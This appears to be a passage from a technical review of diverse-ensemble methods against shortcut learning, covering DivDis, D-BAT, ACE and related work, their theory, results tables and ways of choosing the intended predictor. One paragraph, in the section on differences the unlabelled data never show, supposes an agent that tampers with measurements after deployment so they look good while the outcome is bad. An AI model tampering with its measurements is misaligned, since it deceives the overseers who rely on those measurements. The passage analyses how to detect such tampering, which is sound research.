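Developers could generate new combinations instead of collecting them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The method, DiffDiv, trains this model on source pictures whose features always occur together. If training stops at the right time, the model also produces combinations absent from the source pictures, such as a heart in a colour that no source heart had. DiffDiv then trains the classifiers to disagree on 3,000 generated pictures.

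The experiments used ensembles of 100 networks and five disagreement losses, one of them adapted from DivDis. Without a disagreement loss, all 100 networks relied on the same shortcut. The table shows the share of networks that switched to another feature with real and with generated unlabelled pictures.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Best loss, real | Best loss, generated | DivDis loss, real | DivDis loss, generated |
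|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites (simple shapes) | colour | 16% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| UTKFace (faces) | ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| CelebA (faces) | pale skin | 14% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Scimeca and colleagues describe the generated pictures as largely comparable to real ones. Their measures of how much the predictions differed support this, since the results for the two kinds of picture were almost always within 5% of each other. But with the best loss, about a third fewer networks stopped relying on the shortcut when the pictures were generated, so similar amounts of disagreement evidently came with fewer new features.

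Even the networks that switched may not be usable. The experimenters assigned each network to the feature on which it did best, even if it did poorly on all of them. On CelebA, the loss that made 9% of the networks switch also lowered average accuracy on correlated pictures from 85.7% to 65.0%. Many of these networks no longer fit the source data well, although the approach requires every member to do so. Accuracy fell similarly with real unlabelled pictures, so the generator is not the only cause.

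Choosing when to stop training the generator is also difficult. Early in training, it produces many new combinations but poor pictures. Later, the pictures improve but new combinations become rarer, until nearly all the pictures show combinations in its training data. Scimeca and colleagues tracked this on ColorDSprites with a classifier trained on the full dataset, including the combinations withheld from the generator, so a developer who lacks those combinations could not run the same check.

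DiffDiv assumes that the generator separates the relevant features on its own. If every cow in the source data wears an ear tag, the generator has to produce a cow without one. It also assumes that the classifiers cannot easily recognise generated pictures, since otherwise they could use the $t$ shortcut.

### Hard examples from the training set

Rubinstein and colleagues use no additional inputs at all. Their method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification, applies D-BAT's agreement loss to the labelled training examples and gives example $n$ the weight

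$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble's loss on that example and $\bar\ell$ is its average loss on the batch. Early in training, when the average loss might be 2, an example with a loss of 2 has a weight of 0.5. Once the average has fallen to 0.5, an example that still has a loss of 2 has a weight of 8. The pressure to disagree therefore concentrates on examples that remain difficult after the ensemble has learned the others.

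The averaged predictions of five models trained this way reached 48.7% accuracy on the artistic pictures in ImageNet-R. An ensemble trained with the DivDis loss reached 41.8%, even though it had used ImageNet-R itself as unlabelled data.

The hard examples probably don't account for all of the gain. To save time, the method applies the disagreement loss to only one randomly chosen pair of models per batch. Five models trained this way scored 42.4% on ImageNet-A. When all five had to disagree in every batch, the score fell to 37.6%, no better than a single model's. Rubinstein and colleagues also noticed that random pairing sometimes makes models differ even without a disagreement loss, so much of the gain may come from the pairing.

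On ordinary Waterbirds, the best of four models reached a worst-group accuracy of about 83%, against 76.5% for standard training, 78.3% for D-BAT and 87.2% for DivDis. D-BAT and DivDis used the validation pictures for disagreement, so 83% is a good result for a method without them. However, the few training birds on the wrong background are the ones that are hard for a background classifier. If bird type and background were completely correlated, there would be no such birds. The hard examples would be blurred, mislabelled or difficult for some other reason, and disagreement on them need not involve the shortcut.

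Training the models to disagree on labelled examples also brings back the conflict between disagreement and accuracy that unlabelled data had removed. The version of the ensemble that best detected corrupted pictures gave five different answers to nearly every picture, including ordinary test photographs, and its accuracy on those photographs was 1.0%.

### Small changes to known inputs

Pagliardini and colleagues tried making disagreement inputs by altering source inputs. For a source input $x$, they searched for the change $\delta$ that minimises the predictors' agreement while staying smaller than a limit $\epsilon$:

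$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert < \epsilon} \mathcal{A}_{x+\delta}(h_1, h_2).$$

Searching for inputs on which the two predictors disagree worked on points in a plane, where D-BAT's second predictor learned the more complex of two features. It reportedly does not work for deep networks on complex inputs such as images. These networks are so sensitive that a tiny change to the pixels can usually make two predictors disagree, even if both rely on the background. The search therefore satisfies the loss without producing a new combination such as a cow in the desert. The method assumes that meaningful new combinations lie close to known inputs, but in pixels a cow in the desert is a long way from a cow on grass.

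### Collecting inputs during use

Developers could also release the system, save the inputs it receives and retrain the ensemble on them. This would eventually solve the problem for common changes. If a tenth of the cows live in deserts, a few hundred pictures of cows will include plenty of desert ones.

Collecting unlabelled inputs during use takes much longer when the inputs are rare. If a certain kind makes up one in 10,000, the system must process about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of receiving at least one of that kind. Until the developers retrain it, the system uses whatever rule it has already learned, so this approach is suitable only if early mistakes are acceptable.

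### Differences that the unlabelled data never show

Under Lee and colleagues' second definition, two hypotheses count as the same if they agree on every input in the unlabelled dataset. This does little harm to average accuracy. But suppose two hypotheses differ on one input in a million, and a mistake on that input would be disastrous. A random sample the size of Camelyon17's unlabelled set, 600,030 images, has about a 55% chance of containing no such input. Nothing in the sample would then lead DivDis, D-BAT or ACE to separate the two hypotheses.

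One such image would hardly help, because it would contribute only 1/600,030 of D-BAT's agreement loss. DivDis would select it for labelling only if the heads already disagreed on it. D-BAT's theoretical bound is on average error, and a mistake on one input in a million barely changes that average, however much damage the mistake does.

Collecting more data reduces the risk only if the dangerous input can occur during collection. In the measurement-tampering task, ACE had examples of fake successes, in which the measurements looked good but the outcome was bad. But an agent might have no opportunity to tamper until after deployment. "The outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" would then agree on every unlabelled example, however large or varied the dataset. A gradient penalty might still produce two predictors that depend on different parts of the input, but the developers would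 have to choose between them without any example on which the predictors give different answers.

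## Whether a small ensemble contains the intended hypothesis

Even with ideal unlabelled inputs, DivDis, D-BAT and ACE train only a few predictors, usually two. Selection can succeed only if one of them is close to the intended hypothesis on the inputs that matter. For an ensemble $h_1, \dots, h_K$ and a chosen member $h_c$, the error splits into two parts:

$$\text{err}(h_c) = \min_i \text{err}(h_i) + \big[\text{err}(h_c) - \min_i \text{err}(h_i)\big].$$

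Extra labels can reduce the part in brackets but not the best member's error. Benoit and colleagues therefore consider training for diversity the critical stage.

A head's error has to be measured on the inputs where the animal rule and the background rule disagree. If a tenth of the animals stand on the wrong background, the background rule is right 90% of the time but wrong on every cow in the desert. A head that gets half of the mismatched pictures right, and all of the others, scores 95%. Both look close to the animal rule on average, but they get at least half of the mismatched pictures wrong.

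### Assuming that the truth is in the class

Results in learning theory often assume that the true function belongs to the class the learner searches. That assumption can mean three different things here:

- The network can represent the intended hypothesis. This is easy to grant, since a large enough network can approximate almost any function.
- The intended hypothesis fits the source data as well as any other. D-BAT's error bound needs this, and the surgeons' ink marks show how it can fail.
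- One of the $K$ trained predictors is close to the intended hypothesis.

Selection can succeed only if the ensemble contains a trained predictor close to the intended hypothesis. Neither a model class that can represent that hypothesis nor a good fit to the training data guarantees such a predictor. D-BAT's Theorem 3.1 guarantees one, but only for two binary features and ideal target data.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies the related problem of when an algorithm can find the right features in data from several environments. On synthetic data, the accuracy of feature selection rose from 20% to 100% as a measure of diversity increased from 0.1 to 0.6. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 examples helped less once diversity was high. These results are of little help when the correlation is complete, since the shortcut then works equally well in every source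 environment.

### Too many labellings to cover

With $q$ classes and $n$ unlabelled inputs, there are $q^n$ possible labellings, and a sufficiently flexible network could produce any of them and still fit the source data. For two classes and 100 inputs, that is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ labellings. Even if we allow ten mistakes, each predictor is close enough to only about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ of them, so it would take at least $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ predictors to guarantee that one is good enough.

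Nor does requiring the predictors to disagree solve the problem. Benoit and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that, for two classes, there is a set of $2n-1$ hypotheses with these properties:

- Any two of them agree on at most half of the $n$ inputs.
- Each of them agrees with the correct labelling on at most half of the inputs.

The proof uses the Hadamard code, a set of $2n$ strings of $n$ bits in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Suppose one chosen string differs from the correct labelling in some set of positions. Flipping those positions in every string turns the chosen string into the correct labelling and keeps the distances between strings the same. The other $2n-1$ strings therefore each differ from the correct labelling in at least half of the positions.

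The code comes from a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. It consists of the rows and their complements, with 0 written for −1. For $n = 4$, these are the eight strings of four bits that contain an even number of 1s. Suppose the four inputs are a cow on sand, a cow on grass, a camel on sand and a camel on grass, and 1 means "cow". The correct labelling is then 1100, which is already in the code, so the construction needs no flips.

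| Labelling | Rule that produces it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | the animal rule (the truth) | 4 |
| 0101 | the background rule | 2 |
| 1010 | the background rule, reversed | 2 |
| 1111 | always "cow" | 2 |
| 0000 | always "camel" | 2 |
| 0110 | "cow" if animal and background match | 2 |
| 1001 | "cow" if they do not match | 2 |
| 0011 | the animal rule, reversed | 0 |

Leave out the animal rule, and the other seven still satisfy the diversity condition. The best of them scores 50%, the same as guessing.

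A complete code can also miss the truth, so the problem isn't limited to this construction, which leaves out the truth even though it is the only labelling that could join the other seven without breaking the condition. For 1,024 inputs, the complete code has 2,048 labellings, but for some possible truths the best of them is right on only 528 inputs, or 51.6%.

The proposition is stated for every $n$, which is slightly too broad. Its proof needs a Hadamard matrix with $n$ rows, which can exist only if $n$ is 1, 2 or a multiple of 4. With three inputs, at most four labellings can satisfy the condition, not six. This restriction hardly matters for a large dataset. Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for $q$ classes, in which $qn-1$ hypotheses each have accuracy at most $1/q$. This version requires $q$ to be prime and $n$ to be a power of $q$, so it doesn't cover the 65 classes of Office-Home.

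### What the network's biases rule out

Proposition 2 shows that a useless diverse ensemble exists, but not that training would find it. Neural networks tend to label similar pictures alike, and in the cow example this is enough to make the method work. The source data contain cows on grass and camels on sand, so a network that generalises normally will label new pictures of these kinds correctly. Of the seven bad labellings, only the background rule also gets these pictures right.

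As in the two-feature example, only the two rules and their blends, "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$", meet this requirement. Of these, only the animal rule disagrees with the background rule on half of the inputs. Two predictors are therefore enough, but ordinary generalisation has already excluded most hypotheses, and the disagreement loss only has to select from the few that remain. Benoit and colleagues also conclude that diversity helps only when the learning algorithm's biases suit the task.

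In a favourable case, a small ensemble can include a close match to the intended hypothesis. Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads on points in a plane, and the heads spanned all the consistent boundaries. If those boundaries pass through the centre, they cover a range of 90 degrees. Twenty evenly spaced heads would then lie 4.7 degrees apart, and every consistent line would be within 2.4 degrees of one of them. If the intended boundary is one of those lines and the points are spread evenly around the centre, the closest head would misclassify at most 1.3% of them.

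Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that DivDis can cover the near-optimal functions if it has enough heads. The number of heads needed depends on how many ways the functions can vary. A straight line through a fixed point has one adjustable number, its angle. Ten adjustable numbers with 20 possible values each give about ten trillion combinations, and image networks have millions of adjustable numbers. For a small ensemble to be enough, the networks' biases have to narrow the range of functions that training is likely to find.

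Benoit and colleagues measured those biases with an agreement score. To score a hypothesis $h$, they label a set of inputs with it, train two networks on those labels from different random starting weights, and check how often the networks $g_1$ and $g_2$ agree on new inputs:

$$\text{AS}(h) = \Pr_x\,[g_1(x) = g_2(x)].$$

A high score means networks of this kind extend the hypothesis to new inputs consistently. The table gives the scores, with the accuracy of D-BAT's and DivDis's predictors in brackets (worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds). The CIFAR-10 task is to tell five of the ten categories from the other five, so guessing scores 50%. The random hypothesis has correct labels on the source data and arbitrary ones elsewhere.

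| Data and network | Intended | Random | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 (60.1%) | 0.81 (57.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, simple fully connected network (MLP) | 0.80 | – | 0.89 (56.1%) | 0.85 (58.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.76 | – | 0.90 (59.2%) | 0.87 (57.7%) |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 without pretraining | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.89 (25.3%) | 0.91 (28.9%) |
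| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 with pretraining | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.86 (59.1%) | 0.86 (81.3%) |

The trained predictors are not arbitrary labellings, so the worst case in Proposition 2 poorly describes what training produces. Yet most of them are far from the intended hypothesis. On Waterbirds, pretraining raised worst-group accuracy by 34 points for D-BAT and 52 for DivDis, while the agreement scores fell slightly. A developer could not tell from the agreement score whether the ensemble contains the right predictor.

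### The appeal to natural abstractions

Daniels and colleagues support their case for ACE with the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that people and neural networks tend to find the same limited set of natural divisions. If this is true, there are few serious candidates for the intended hypothesis, and the heads of a small ensemble might learn them all instead of "concept interpolations", which are blends of several concepts.

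Some evidence counts against the assumption that networks and people favour the same divisions. In 2022, Atanov and colleagues searched for labellings on which networks agree and found many, including the one used as the shortcut in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Many of these labellings differed from the human categories, but networks still extended them consistently to new pictures.

The effect of pretraining offers a rough test. Benoit and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-CC from several starting points. All but the first were pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs. The table shows worst-group accuracy for each.

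| Starting point | Human labels in pretraining | Standard training | D-BAT, second predictor | DivDis, better head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| SwAV | no | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| SimCLRv2 | no | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| MoCo-v2 | no | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | yes | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |

Pretraining without labels helped considerably in one case out of three, which suggests that networks don't reliably learn the division between landbirds and waterbirds from unlabelled photographs alone. Pretraining with labels did much better, but ImageNet's labels include dozens of kinds of bird, so people had already specified which differences between birds matter. These results cover one task and encoders from around 2020, and newer encoders trained on far more data may come closer to human concepts.

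A division can also be natural without being the intended one. The distinction between land and water is at least as natural as the one between landbirds and waterbirds. The hypothesis could shorten the list of candidates, but someone would still have to choose among them.

### No network is best for all unlabelled data

Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining and found the gap of 10 to 20 points between the best and second-best networks. On Office-Home, a vision transformer pretrained with labels reached 75.9% accuracy with standard training, 79.2% with D-BAT and 70.7% with DivDis. A ResNet-50 reached 58.3%, 58.2% and 55.9%, respectively. DivDis's better head did worse than standard training on seven of the ten combinations.

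Benoit and colleagues built an experiment to show why a developer may not be able to search for a good network once and then keep using it. The intended task was again to separate five CIFAR-10 categories from the other five. They added two spurious labellings, one that an MLP tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. All three labellings agreed in the source data. They then made two sets of unlabelled data from the remaining pictures and trained D-BAT on each.

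| Unlabelled data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended labels always oppose the MLP's shortcut and match the ResNet's half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Intended labels always oppose the ResNet's shortcut and match the MLP's half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Which network performed better depended on the unlabelled data, even though the source data stayed the same. D-BAT's first predictor learns whichever shortcut its network is biased towards, and the second learns to disagree with the first. As the linear example in Proposition 1 suggested, the second predictor learns the intended labels when they oppose the shortcut on every unlabelled example, but not when they oppose it on only half. When the experimenters gradually changed one unlabelled set into the other, one network's accuracy fell steadily towards chance as the other's rose. A vision transformer and a ResNet-18 showed a similar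 reversal.

The experiment used data designed to produce this effect and tested only D-BAT, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary data. But it does show that a network's good performance on one dataset is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

### Larger ensembles

Adding members beyond two did not help Benoit and colleagues close the gap between networks. The table shows the best member's accuracy with the second-best network for each method and dataset. For Waterbirds-CC, this is accuracy on the worst group.

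| Dataset and method | 2 members | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

D-BAT trains its members in sequence, so the best one cannot get worse as the ensemble grows. On Waterbirds-CC, its third, fourth and fifth members each scored about 45%.

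The two-feature example suggests one reason why extra members add so little. Once two DivDis heads have learned $a$ and $b$, a third that fits the source data can only copy one of them or compute a blend. The blends have the lower loss because they share 0.22 nats with each of the first two heads, while a copy shares 0.69 nats with the head it copies. The third head therefore learns a blend, which is not a function anyone wants. Waterbirds-CC is also a poor test of what more heads could do, because it has only two features to find. On Collages, where four features predict the label, the average for the best classifiers rose when Teney and colleagues increased their ensemble from 8 to 96.

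When DivDis was used with a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-CC, the best head's accuracy fell as the number of heads grew towards 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the loss works poorly with more than about eight heads because it averages over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two heads that compute the same function barely affect the average. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead, but did not test this.

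The ImageNet experiments of Rubinstein and colleagues separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of having a better member. Averaging their ordinary ensembles, whose members differed in training settings, gave 39.9% accuracy on ImageNet-A with five members and 42.5% with 50. The best single member, chosen with test labels, scored 38.5% in both cases, so the 45 additional models improved the average without adding a better member. With their own method, the averaged accuracy rose from 43.0% to 50.6%, and some of this gain may also have come from errors cancelling out. The best members of the five-model ensembles trained with the DivDis and D-BAT losses scored 35.8% and 36.6%, below the 37.9% of a single ordinary model, so averaging good predictors with bad ones does not fully explain the weak ImageNet results for these losses.

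More recent work also finds that ordinary ensembles, whose networks differ only by chance, are hard to beat. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* compares several ways of making networks differ, using accuracy or loss on unfamiliar data. On images, an ordinary ensemble did better than one larger network. Removing the strongest directions from the weights did not improve the ensemble further, but a loss that penalised networks for representing the same similarities between examples improved it substantially. In language modelling, neither that loss nor three other approaches, including negative correlation learning, beat ordinary ensembles.

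For some simple models, though not for neural networks, it is possible to list every hypothesis that fits the data well instead of sampling a few. *REALITrees* (2026) lists every decision tree whose performance is close to the best and uses the list as a committee for choosing which inputs to label. If the intended rule is a tree of the permitted kind and fits the data well, it is certain to be on the list.

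### Hypotheses proposed by language models

A language model can propose hypotheses as text or code, but its proposals may also miss the right one. *HypoSpace* (2025) measures the share of valid hypotheses a model recovers when the data allow several. In a task with logical formulas, every model tested recovered 0% of the valid hypotheses when the formulas were complex. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer current.

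*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that a model's solutions to the same programming task contradicted one another 2.79 times as often, on average, when the task description left out information. On many tasks, however, all the solutions followed a single interpretation, and models often missed the correct one. Drawing more solutions did not fix this on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The problem was smaller for tasks whose descriptions included sample inputs and outputs.

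Asking a model for varied hypotheses can make the set less likely to include the right one. In a pilot for *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026), a model proposed several readings of a fact, and a search system used them to look for the matching category. When the prompt asked for diverse readings, they overlapped less, but together they found the right category less often. Each reading's chance of having that category among its top 200 results fell by 3 to 8 percentage points. The comparison with DivDis is loose because these models sample proposals and don't train on a disagreement loss.

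### Combining members instead of picking one

An ensemble may contain the right information even if no member is the intended hypothesis. Daniels and colleagues suggest that its members could act as a "basis" from which someone constructs the intended concept. The two-feature example shows how this could work. Suppose three heads have learned $a$, "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$". Their accuracies at predicting $b$ are 50%, 75% and 75%, but

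$$b = (a \text{ or } b) + (a \text{ and } b) - a$$

on all four inputs. A majority vote would give a different result. On $(0,1)$ the three heads answer 0, 1 and 0, and on $(1,0)$ they answer 1, 1 and 0, so the vote follows $a$, the shortcut. The combination has to give the heads the right weights, including a negative one.

Combining heads cannot repair some ensembles. If one head predicts from the background, and another does the same except in bright pictures, they disagree often enough to satisfy a disagreement loss. But neither prediction depends on the animal, so no combination of the two does either.

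Combining members also takes more labels than picking one. The three heads in the example produce two patterns of answers that never occur in the source data, and someone has to label an input for each. With two classes, $K$ heads can produce up to $2^K$ patterns, although a simple rule such as a weighted sum would not need a label for each. Picking a member only requires enough labels to tell which of the $K$ heads is best.

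## Choosing the intended predictor

After training, someone has to decide which head to keep. Every head fits the source labels, so those labels cannot be used to choose between them. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose a DivDis head. Two use labels for target inputs, and in the third, a person looks at which part of an image each head relies on.

### Labels for contested or random inputs

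Active querying ranks every target input $x$ by the total distance between the heads' predictions,

$$\sum_{i \ne j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

and a person labels the $m$ inputs at the top of the list. The head with the most correct answers on them wins. A cow in the desert ranks high because the animal head and the background head confidently give opposite answers. A cow on grass ranks low because they agree.

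If the question has two possible answers and two heads disagree, exactly one head is right, so one correct label is enough to choose between the animal rule and the background rule.

With more heads, the ranking favours inputs that split them evenly. Four confident heads have a total disagreement of 8 if they split two against two and 6 if they split three against one. An even split removes the most heads, as in query by committee. But DivDis chooses all $m$ inputs at once, so they may all separate heads 1 and 2 from heads 3 and 4. Two heads then remain tied even after the person labels all of the inputs.

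Random querying instead labels a random subset of the target data. People can do the labelling before anyone has trained the heads, but many labels fall on inputs where the heads agree, so they don't help choose between heads. At a mix rate of 0.1, this is true of nine labels in ten.

### How many labels it takes

On MNIST-CIFAR, active querying found the better of two heads with a single label. Random querying also worked, with a budget of 32 labels.

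Lee and colleagues ran a larger test on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, with budgets from 4 to 128 target labels. They compared DivDis with two methods that train on these labels. One trains as usual on the source data plus examples that break the correlation. The other, from Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains the last layer on a small set balanced across the groups. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either method with 128.

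DivDis had unlabelled target pictures that the other two methods lacked, so the comparison isn't only about labels. But those methods received examples chosen by group, which requires knowing the spurious feature. The result supports the DivDis procedure as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of using the labels to choose a head rather than to train on them.

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues prove a bound for random querying. Suppose there are $N$ heads, and the best one's error on the target data is lower than the second best's by $\Delta$. The best head wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of labels is at least

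$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its true value. For any one head, the chance that its measured error is off by more than $\Delta/2$ is at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. If no head's error is off by that much, the best head also has the lowest measured error. Summing this bound over all $N$ heads and setting the total equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

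The bound does not depend on the size of the network, and it depends only weakly on the number of heads. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, two heads need 36 labels and 64 heads need 63. The gap $\Delta$ matters much more, because halving it quadruples the number of labels.

If one head is the intended rule and the other is the shortcut, $\Delta$ equals the mix rate. The table compares the bound with the number of random labels needed for a 95% chance of including at least one input on which the heads disagree. If the labels are correct, one such input is enough to identify the intended head.

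| Mix rate | Random labels, by the bound | Random labels actually needed | Labels with active querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 877 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 87,641 | 299 | 1 |

The bound is so much higher because it has to cover cases where both heads make mistakes, and because it treats their errors as separate quantities even though the errors come from the same inputs.

It does not apply to active querying, which labels an unrepresentative sample. For example, the pictures the heads disagree on most might all be blurred, and the head that does better on blurred pictures might do worse on the rest. For two heads, a safer compromise is to label a random sample of the inputs on which they disagree. This wastes no labels, and the head with the lower error across all the inputs where they disagree also has the lower error on the target data.

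### Wrong labels and imperfect heads

If one head matches the intended rule but the person labelling contested inputs is wrong 20% of the time, a single label picks the right head 80% of the time. The majority of five labels is right about 94% of the time, and the majority of nine about 98%. These figures assume the mistakes are independent. If the person mistakes every cow in the desert for a camel, more labels of the same kind only make the wrong choice look more certain.

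The heads may be wrong too. The better head on MNIST-CIFAR recognised only about three quarters of the vehicles. If the other head always followed the digit, and the vehicle head's mistakes were unrelated to the digit, the vehicle head would be right on three quarters of the pictures where the two heads disagree. Labelling one such picture at random would then select the vehicle head 75% of the time, and labelling five would select it about 90% of the time. Active querying probably needed only one label because it picks pictures on which both heads are very confident, and the vehicle head is likely to be more accurate when it is confident.

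The two kinds of error compound. If the better head is right on 75% of the contested inputs and the labels are right 80% of the time, each label favours the better head only 65% of the time. With five labels, the choice is then correct about 76% of the time, and it takes about 25 labels to get back to 94%.

In some ensembles, no number of labels is enough to select the intended rule, because no head has learned it. Let $a$ be a grass background and $b$ the shape of a cow. Suppose that the intended rule is to label a picture "cow" if it has $b$, but the two heads have learned "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$". A labeled picture of a cow in the desert selects "$a$ or $b$", which misclassifies a camel on grass as a cow. A labeled picture of a camel on grass selects "$a$ and $b$", which misclassifies a cow in the desert as a camel. If both kinds of picture are equally common, each head is right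 on half of the inputs where the heads disagree.

The labels can at least expose this problem. A head that ranks first with nine correct answers out of 16 has probably not learned the intended rule, so the top head's score matters as well as its rank.

### Heat maps on source data

Lee and colleagues' third method needs no target labels. It uses Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map of the regions that most increased a network's score for a label. On a source picture from MNIST-CIFAR, both heads gave the same answer, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the label should describe the vehicle can choose the right head from this one picture. The maps for six more randomly chosen pictures were just as clear. Where a dataset already has outlines of the relevant objects, as ImageNet and COCO do for many pictures, a program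 could compare the heat maps with those outlines.

Unlike any labelling method, this method and the gradient inspection that Teney and colleagues suggest can work even when the heads agree on every available input, as with the ear tags.

But MNIST-CIFAR is an unusually easy case, because the two features occupy separate halves of the image. In the CelebA-CC task that pairs an open mouth with lipstick, both heads would presumably highlight the mouth. Colour and shape in Coloured MNIST are also hard to tell apart on a heat map, since they belong to the same digit. A heat map shows which region a head relies on, and a person has to infer which feature it uses there.

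### Active learning with one pretrained model

A developer can also ask for informative labels without training an ensemble. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, used a single model and asked for labels where it was least confident, that is, where

$$a(x) = -\max_y\, p(y \mid x)$$

was highest. After each batch of labels, they trained the model again on everything labelled so far. They compared this with labelling the same number of random inputs.

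| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy over random labels | Reduction in labels for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird, with background as the shortcut | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam | animal species in pictures from new camera sites | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson | whether a person is present, with buildings and trees as the shortcut | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Amazon | star rating of reviews by new reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times |

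On Waterbirds, the model selected birds on the "wrong" background for labeling far more often than chance, although it had no information that the background mattered. Its accuracy on those birds rose by 25 points on average. The advantage over labeling randomly chosen images grew as such birds became rarer.

Pretraining was essential, because without it choosing uncertain inputs was no better than choosing random ones, and sometimes worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network represents the bird and the background in a way that makes them easier to separate. A modest difference in accuracy supports this. A linear classifier trained to name both from the network's features was right 40% of the time with pretraining and 31% without, compared with 25% for guessing.

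*Plex* (2022) also found that pretraining makes active learning more efficient. Choosing uncertain inputs instead of random ones reduced the labels needed for the same accuracy by roughly 30% for models pretrained on JFT, a very large image collection, and by roughly 20% for models pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-21k. *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) seems to contradict this, because using a pretrained network to choose the inputs made an existing method worse at most of the label budgets it tried. But that experiment used the labels to train a second network from random weights, and the inputs a pretrained network is uncertain about may not be the most useful ones for training an untrained network.

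Even with pretraining, the method did no better than random labelling on Camelyon17 tumour images and satellite images, and sometimes did worse. These images differ greatly from the photographs used for pretraining.

Active learning with a single model also misses the model's confident mistakes, a problem DivDis was designed to avoid. If the model has learned the background rule and is certain that a cow in the desert is a camel, it never selects that picture for labeling. The Waterbirds experiment used data in which 5% of the birds were on the wrong background, so the model could encounter exceptions early. If the correlation were complete, two DivDis heads that confidently disagreed would flag the picture immediately. Active learning has the advantage once new labels arrive, because the model keeps learning from them, whereas DivDis can only return one of its existing heads.

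### Corrections in words

Written statements can replace many labels. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) corrected text classifiers with statements such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". One to seven statements raised accuracy by about 1 to 4 points on parts of a review dataset. Matching a small set of statements could take as many as 100 labelled examples.

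Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, developed a similar system for images and tested it with 26 people who were not experts:

1. The participant sees pictures of one class, with those the model got right on one side and those it got wrong on the other.
2. The participant completes a sentence about what the model often gets wrong, for example with the word "forest".
3. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, divides the pictures into those that fit the description and those that do not. The participant sees how well this separates mistakes from correct answers and can try again.
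4. The system divides the training pictures of that class in the same way and retrains the last layer to reduce whichever part has the higher loss.

Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, all with the same pretrained network.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.4 | 31.1 |
| Standard, with classes balanced | 48.6 | 65.8 |
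| Clarify, average participant | 69.8 | 83.7 |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 88.8 |
| Group DRO, with labels for the spurious feature | 81.3 | 89.2 |

The best participants matched group DRO without labelling any images. However, the average is somewhat inflated because the experimenters counted only each participant's most successful phrase. They chose that phrase by worst-group accuracy, which an ordinary user could not measure without labels for the spurious feature.

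The study also provides evidence about how well people recognise what a classifier has learned. Many participants wrote "trees", "forest" or "water" for Waterbirds, but others wrote "birds" or "wings". According to *Clarify*, some people described the class instead of the mistake, and some noticed only very obvious errors, such as those involving a large object. The system cannot help with failures that are hard to put into words or that require specialist knowledge.

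A person was still needed even when descriptions could be generated automatically. On several ImageNet classes, the developers compared their own descriptions with those of Bias-to-Text, a program that extracts keywords from a model's mistakes. The program's top keywords often just named something similar to the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. Retraining on these keywords lowered accuracy on the pictures they singled out from 45.2% to 44.3%, while retraining on the developers' descriptions raised accuracy on the harder pictures from 21.1% to 28.7%.

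Like other reweighting methods, Clarify needs examples that break the correlation. If every cow in the labelled data stands on grass, a classifier that relies on the background makes no mistakes for a participant to describe. With a diverse ensemble, a person could instead look at the target pictures on which two heads disagree and describe which feature each head seems to use.

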